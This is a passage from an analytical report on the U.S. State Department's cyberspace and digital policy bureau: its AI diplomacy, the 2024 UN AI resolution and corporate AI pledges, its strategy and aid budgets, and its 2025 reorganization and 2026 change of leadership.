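Young asked how the department planned to bring the various approaches to AI together. Fick described four: the G7 code, the executive order, Bletchley and the EU Act. He wanted them to converge in a framework that suited the United States and its allies and that other countries could join if they respected rights.

Young pointed out that this left open who would take part. Fick said one option was a new alliance of "techno democracies", which people in think tanks had called a T-12 or similar. He and Blinken preferred to put AI on the agenda of existing organizations rather than create new secretariats and meetings. Young asked him to keep the committee informed about whom he would convene and when, and hoped this would happen in the first half of 2024.

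The case for existing bodies is practical, but their members do not all want the same thing. Center acknowledged in February 2024 that countries would develop different legal and regulatory frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’* (2024). In autumn 2024, State and the Commerce Department were also preparing to launch a new group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

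### Rules at home

Fick told Menendez that American foreign policy would rarely be stronger than domestic policy in the same area. Cardin asked in writing whether the United States therefore needed AI regulation to stay competitive. Fick described the administration's work and the discussions in Congress but did not answer yes or no. He was more direct about privacy, writing that the country had no general data protection law and that this "remains a key challenge" when American diplomats ask other governments for commitments on data.

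Schatz asked whether a legal requirement to label AI-generated content would strengthen American diplomacy. Fick cited the companies' voluntary commitments and the government's plans to label its own content, but did not address the legal requirement. Schatz also asked where the department's tools for protecting internet freedom had succeeded. Fick described how diplomats monitor restrictions and build coalitions, but did not name a country that had reversed any restrictions.

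### The $15 million

In his opening statement, Fick said that the private sector had multiplied a $15 million American commitment to AI for development "several times over". He was more modest in his written answers to Cardin. Blinken had announced in September 2023 that State would *work with Congress* to provide the money. The department expected at least $7.5 million to come from CDP's aid program over five years, partly for AI Connect, which helps poorer countries join debates about AI.

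American companies had added $21 million, according to the U.S. State Department's *United Nations General Assembly Adopts by Consensus U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). That is 1.4 times the government's planned contribution. The release separately mentions more than $9 billion from countries that helped convene the September event, but this was not the private investment Fick had described.

When Cardin asked whether the department needed more resources or authority, Fick requested staff, money and a dedicated foreign aid fund for cyber and digital work. By January, he was thanking Congress for the fund (Fick, 2024).

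### The UN resolution of March 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on March 21, 2024, without a vote. The United States proposed it, and 123 other countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The resolution encourages countries to test AI systems before use, protect human rights and privacy, and help developing countries share in the benefits.

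According to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024), officials traced the resolution to the voluntary commitments, as Fick had done with the G7 code, and said they had negotiated for months. Russia also supported the resolution. It was a success for Fick's norms strategy, achieved through an existing organization.

But the resolution creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and excludes military uses, so countries could support it without accepting inspections or penalties. Roll Call noted that the resolution's effect on China's reported use of AI against Uyghurs was unclear. Cardin and Risch had asked what would make China behave differently, and they could not learn this from China's support for the resolution.

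S/TECH had a visible part in this effort. Center discussed the coming resolution in public in February. He also spoke at a State Department briefing for senior diplomats from 90 countries days before the resolution was adopted, according to CDT, a digital rights group whose chief executive took part. The department credited neither S/TECH nor CDP in its release. Fick oversaw Center's office, but it is unclear whether CDP's own staff negotiated the text.

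### The companies at the UN in September 2024

Fick told The Washington Times in August 2024 that Blinken would meet the main AI companies during the General Assembly the following month. He expected a "massive and well-funded backlash" from developing countries if they did not soon share in AI's benefits. The companies would help find uses that most governments could support, such as weather forecasting, farming and medical diagnosis.

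On September 23, Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight companies. The U.S. State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) put their joint commitment with the department at more than $100 million and listed what each would do:

| Participant | Main pledge |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits, and free AI training for two million more people by 2025 |
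| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models for government projects |
| Google | $10 million for the partnership's aims, alongside a $120 million fund for AI education |
| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028 |
| Meta | More than $10 million over two years to expand the use of open-source AI |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion over two years for data centers, connectivity and training in developing countries |
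| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits for its models, plus training |
| State Department | $10 million, subject to available funds |

The department also planned another $23 million for AI governance and related programs, if Congress agreed.

The pledges are hard to add up. The $100 million total leaves out most of Microsoft's $12 billion, which looks more like commercial expansion than aid. Several companies offered credits for their own products, and IBM was extending an existing program. These contributions could still help governments and small developers that could not otherwise afford the technology, but they are not equivalent to $100 million in new grants.

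CDP's part in the partnership is also unclear. Fick explained its purpose beforehand, but the department's announcement does not name his bureau or say which office would run the partnership. The U.S. State Department's *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI* lists the deadline for expressions of interest as January 31, 2025, eleven days after Biden left office.

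## The May 2024 strategy, the bureau's resources and its fate after Fick

The December 2022 law gave the administration one year to produce an international cyberspace and digital policy strategy. The State Department published the *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* in May 2024, more than four months late. It set priorities for the next three to five years, a period that would outlast the administration.

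### Principles and commitments

The department based the strategy on three principles. It would promote the benefits of technology while respecting international law and human rights. It would treat cybersecurity, economic development and innovation together, because countries cannot build a useful digital economy on insecure networks. It would apply diplomacy to the whole range of digital technology, from undersea cables and satellites to AI.

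Four action areas follow, each with many commitments. These are among the more concrete:

- To build secure digital infrastructure, the United States and Australia would together invest $65 million in undersea cables for Pacific island countries. The American share depended on Congress.
- To align rules on data and technology, American officials would recruit more countries to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, whose privacy certification helps companies move data between countries.
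- To promote responsible state behavior, the United States would press for a permanent UN forum on how governments put the norms for cyberspace into practice.
- To strengthen partners' defenses, the department would use a new aid fund to send help quickly after cyberattacks.

AI appears mainly in the second area. The department warned that governments would not have "the luxury of time" to agree on rules for it. Much of the passage repeats what Fick had told the committee about AI diplomacy in November 2023, but it adds some new plans. The department would seek support for the G7 code from countries and companies outside the G7, and lead a task force on detecting and labeling AI-generated content. It would also help write a guide to using AI in poorer countries and a framework for managing AI's risks to human rights.

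The department listed consensus on guiding principles for AI and investment in the science of testing advanced systems as early signs of success. Consensus is a weak sign, since governments can endorse principles without changing how they use AI.

In the strategy, the department was more candid about domestic rules than Fick had been. It wrote that American influence depended partly on action at home and that the country should lead in holding technology platforms accountable, but it didn't call for an AI law.

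### Digital solidarity

Fick had offered the committee "digital solidarity" as an alternative to Europe's digital sovereignty. In the strategy, the department defines it as a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and support one another. In a footnote, the department credits Pablo Chavez with first promoting the idea in a June 2022 Lawfare article, before Fick took office.

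A government that pursues digital sovereignty wants authority over the data, infrastructure and technology companies within its territory, and may favor domestic suppliers or require companies to store data locally. The department argued that such measures can create an impression of control while harming growth and security. It pointed to Ukraine, which preserved essential government data in the cloud while Russian forces destroyed the buildings that had held it. Ukraine's experience is a good argument against keeping all of a country's data on its own soil.

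The idea is less persuasive as a bargain between equals. Allies would give up data localization, digital services taxes and network usage fees, which fall heavily on large American companies. The United States would offer aid and help against attacks, but would have to change little of its own law. Some allies also feared that American authorities could reach data held by American cloud companies. The department replied that the CLOUD Act, the American law at issue, provides for agreements with legal protections. That answer addresses access to data, but not the broader worry about depending on another country's companies and goodwill.

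The strategy also did not settle the dispute within Washington over digital trade. The department promised to keep arguing against data localization, seven months after the US Trade Representative had reversed its position on the issue. Like Fick in his written answers, the department supported both data flows and governments' freedom to regulate in the public interest.

### What Congress had asked for

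The 2022 law required the strategy to review how well the President's tools for deterring attacks had worked. The public text lists these tools, including sanctions, law enforcement, diplomatic isolation and cyber operations. It also reports that 39 countries joined in condemning China's role in the 2021 Microsoft Exchange hack, up from 27 that had pledged in 2019 to hold states accountable. These figures measure the coalition's size, not its effect on China. The strategy also describes China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks.

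Congress had also asked whether State had enough money, staff and expertise. The strategy's public text gives no staffing or operating budget for CDP, and State promises only to work with Congress on the department's legal authorities. The text says that State will lead the agencies involved in cyber diplomacy, but does not explain how State and the National Cyber Director will divide that work. Portman had warned about this overlap. The law allowed a classified annex, which could hold fuller answers.

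### Staff and aid money

According to GAO, the department allocated CDP 108 positions and about $24 million for operations in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The department requested about $25 million and two more positions for 2025. CDP was somewhat larger than the security bureau that was planned in 2019, but it also covered a much wider range of subjects.

Foreign aid came from separate accounts. After attacks on Ukraine, Albania and Costa Rica, the department had to assemble help from one-time grants and other programs. Fick told The Record (*State Department cyber bureau preps funding blitz aimed at boosting allies' defenses*) that American diplomats reached Albania quickly after Iranian hackers took government services offline in 2022, but that technical assistance took months to arrive. Painter, the former coordinator, said that in his time "you begged, borrowed and stole" to get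 a little aid money.

Congress created the Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies Fund in December 2023, in that year's State Department authorization act. In late March 2024, Biden signed the law that put $50 million into it, according to The Record's *America's cyber ambassador on how to spend $50 million in foreign aid*.

The bureau's aid accounts grew from $17 million to more than $90 million, The Record reported later that year. The larger figure combined the new fund with the bureau's regular money and its share of CHIPS Act money, so it was not a single annual budget. Fick said requests for technology aid came to about $500 million, more than five times what was available.

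The bureau planned to commit almost $35 million to nine projects by October 1, 2024. One, called FALCON, would pay private specialists to help a country under cyberattack, ideally within 48 hours of its request. Another would connect Pacific islands to a cable that Google was already laying. The islands were too small to attract a commercial cable, but modest government contributions could extend Google's to reach them.

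### Costa Rica and Albania

Costa Rica offers the best evidence that this aid could work. In 2022, ransomware attacks disrupted its health care, tax collection and customs, and the country declared a national emergency. The United States provided $25 million for equipment, software and technical support, and helped set up a center to monitor government networks.

According to a column in The Cipher Brief, American help allowed a Costa Rican oil refinery to repel another ransomware attack at the end of 2024. The column argues for continuing such aid, so it is not a neutral evaluation, but it does cite a specific case.

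Latesha Love-Grayer, a GAO director, made a larger claim at a House hearing in April 2025. She said that Costa Rica had changed many of its cyber policies after working with CDP, and that this made Intel secure enough to invest $1.2 billion there. In the transcript, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), she adds that Intel probably would not have invested otherwise. She offered no analysis separating the bureau's influence from the many other factors companies weigh when they choose a site.

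The United States spent more than $50 million strengthening civilian and military networks in Albania and imposed sanctions over the Iranian attack. Smaller attacks followed in 2023 and 2024, so the sanctions evidently did not stop attacks altogether, but the aid may have limited the damage by improving Albania's defenses.

### Unclear roles and scarce specialists

GAO's January 2024 report described three problems the bureau was still working on: unclear roles, hiring and expertise. CDP and the human rights bureau both dealt with free speech and internet access. CDP also overlapped with S/TECH where AI policy met internet governance. CDP officials said their bureau handled broad digital subjects and partnerships, while S/TECH used international partnerships on emerging technology, but much of AI diplomacy fits both descriptions.

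GAO has given two different accounts of S/TECH's chain of command. In its 2024 report, GAO wrote that the office reported to the Deputy Secretary through Fick. In its 2025 testimony, it wrote that the office reported directly to the Secretary. The arrangement may have changed in between, but the testimony doesn't mention a change.

The bureau was operating by 2023 but needed to hire more people and train those it had. Fick acknowledged to GAO that it would struggle to compete with private employers for specialists. He had more success in spreading technical knowledge through the department, which had been his first priority at his confirmation hearing. State made familiarity with cyber issues a criterion for selecting ambassadors, and the bureau aimed to have a trained cyber and digital officer at every embassy by the end of 2024. By March 2025 it had trained more than 250 officers, but GAO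 did not report whether every embassy had one.

Love-Grayer repeated the 2024 findings to the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on Europe on April 29, 2025, at a hearing on reauthorizing the department. GAO had not assessed the bureau's progress on the strategy, and she said it was too early to tell whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results.

The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Keith Self of Texas, questioned how much authority CDP really had, saying that the department had agreed to a UN cybercrime treaty against the bureau's recommendations. Another bureau, responsible for international law enforcement, had led the negotiations. If Self was right, the division of cybercrime work that Fick had defended to Menendez in 2022 had failed in the most important cybercrime negotiation of Fick's term.

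No administration official testified. William Keating of Massachusetts, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the committee's conduct a "troubling abdication" of oversight. Self replied that the Senate had not yet confirmed many officials.

### Fick's departure and the aid freeze

Fick left office on January 20, 2025. He told The Record that he had talked with Trump's transition team about keeping the bureau's programs (*Cyber diplomacy funding halted as US issues broad freeze on foreign aid*). He called foreign assistance "essential" for meeting other countries' demand for technology partnerships. He also said the program used in Costa Rica showed governments the value of working with the United States and helped build agreement against those behind attacks.

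Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid that day. That Friday, Secretary of State Rubio, who had questioned Fick about China as a senator, sent diplomatic posts a directive halting nearly all existing aid. Two people familiar with the matter told The Record that the directive covered CDP's programs. Bachus, who had run the bureau before Fick arrived, became its acting head again.

Costa Rica continued to receive its aid, which The Cipher Brief attributes to the country's leaders, Rubio's intervention and the use of the new cyber fund to pay for it. But the administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which the strategy had named as a partner in much of its work on AI, internet access and digital rights.

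### The bureau divided

On April 22, 2025, Rubio announced a reorganization that would close 132 offices and cut about 15 percent of the department's domestic staff. It would also move CDP from the Deputy Secretary's office to the economic side of the department. Rubio said the department would remove redundant offices and end "non-statutory programs" that did not serve core national interests, according to ExecutiveGov.

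The second of those reasons does not apply to CDP, because Congress had written the bureau into law, but Rubio still moved its staff. An opponent quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025) argued that focusing the bureau mainly on economics would contradict the statute and make Americans less secure.

The department began its layoffs on July 11. Trump, Rubio and their Republican allies praised the layoffs as overdue, while current and former diplomats said the cuts would weaken American influence, according to Fortune (2025). CDP lost between nine and eleven people, including five of the eight who handled relations with particular countries and regions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The department also moved to dismiss Liesyl Franz, who led the security unit, although she could appeal. It reassigned Bachus and fired all five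 civil servants in S/TECH.

Cybersecurity Dive described where each part of CDP was going:

| Part of CDP | Destination in 2025 |
|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | A new Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Remained in CDP |
| Digital Freedom | Effectively closed, with many staff moving to the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy |
| Strategy, programs and communications | Aid managers remained in CDP; the others moved to the economic under secretary's staff |

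The Bureau of Emerging Threats is under the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. Rubio's plan therefore closely resembles the division Pompeo approved in January 2021, which put security under arms control and digital policy under economics. In slides from 2018, the department had warned of coordination problems under such a split.

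Painter made essentially the same objection in 2025, calling the split "short-sighted and illogical" and predicting "turf wars". Other critics feared the split would slow responses to major attacks, because the security experts would no longer share a bureau with the people managing aid. The department replied that many of the offices it was eliminating had outdated purposes or duplicated others' work.

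The administration's argument about duplication had some merit. GAO had found overlap between CDP and both the human rights bureau and S/TECH, and putting emerging technology under one bureau could reduce some of it. But that doesn't explain why cybersecurity had to leave CDP. At the House hearing in April, all three witnesses advised keeping the bureau's subjects together, but they differed on whom it should report to. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thought the reporting line mattered less than integration, while Love-Grayer said that a lower position could force the bureau to compete for resources.

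### A successor

In March 2026, Trump nominated Adam Cassady to succeed Fick, according to the White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026). Cassady was a senior official at the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. He appeared before the committee on April 16 with four other nominees, as Fick had done.

Risch, now the chairman, presented the reorganization as an expansion. He said CDP had gained a science and technology mission and would play a major part in the administration's AI Action Plan, its technology agreements with other countries and the security of undersea infrastructure. Some of that mission had belonged to the science and technology adviser's office, which the department was closing, as FedScoop had reported the year before.

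Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the committee's senior Democrat, said in a written question that the reorganization had split CDP and moved much of its cyber and technology talent to Emerging Threats. Yet the 2022 law made CDP's ambassador the department's principal cyber official, with a role in efforts to deter adversaries. She asked Cassady to commit to the bureau's congressional mandate. He answered "Yes", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript, but did not explain how he would carry out that role with the security unit in another bureau.

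Risch also asked how Cassady would combine CDP's original cyber functions with its new responsibilities. Cassady wrote that bringing in science and technology had increased collaboration and reduced overlap. He gave no examples and did not mention the departure of the security unit.

His answers about who was responsible for AI were clearer than Fick's. He told Shaheen that CDP now led the department's work on critical and emerging technologies, the field S/TECH had been created to cover. But Emerging Threats would also deal with concerns about AI, according to Nextgov/FCW, so CDP would not handle the whole subject.

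At the hearing, Shaheen asked Cassady whether Nvidia should be allowed to sell advanced chips to China. Fick had relied on controls on such chips in his answer to Cardin in 2023. Cassady said the administration was balancing prosperity and national security, and he had no strong view yet because he had not received classified briefings. Shaheen told him that, according to briefings she had heard, the chips would give China's industry "a real jumpstart".

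David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked Cassady in writing how he would resist the EU's AI Act. Cassady promised to press Europe to avoid excessive regulation and to promote the American example of "cutting red tape". Fick had also lobbied against parts of the Act, and both men opposed data localization and supported an open internet. But Cassady did not use the phrase "digital solidarity" in his opening statement or written answers.

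Under the 2022 law, the new administration's update to the strategy was due by January 20, 2026. No senator asked Cassady about it in written questions.

The Senate confirmed Cassady on August 7, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, according to MeriTalk. Senators voted on him together with more than 70 other nominees, so the count is weak evidence that he had less support than Fick, whom the Senate had confirmed by voice vote. The post had been empty for over eighteen months.
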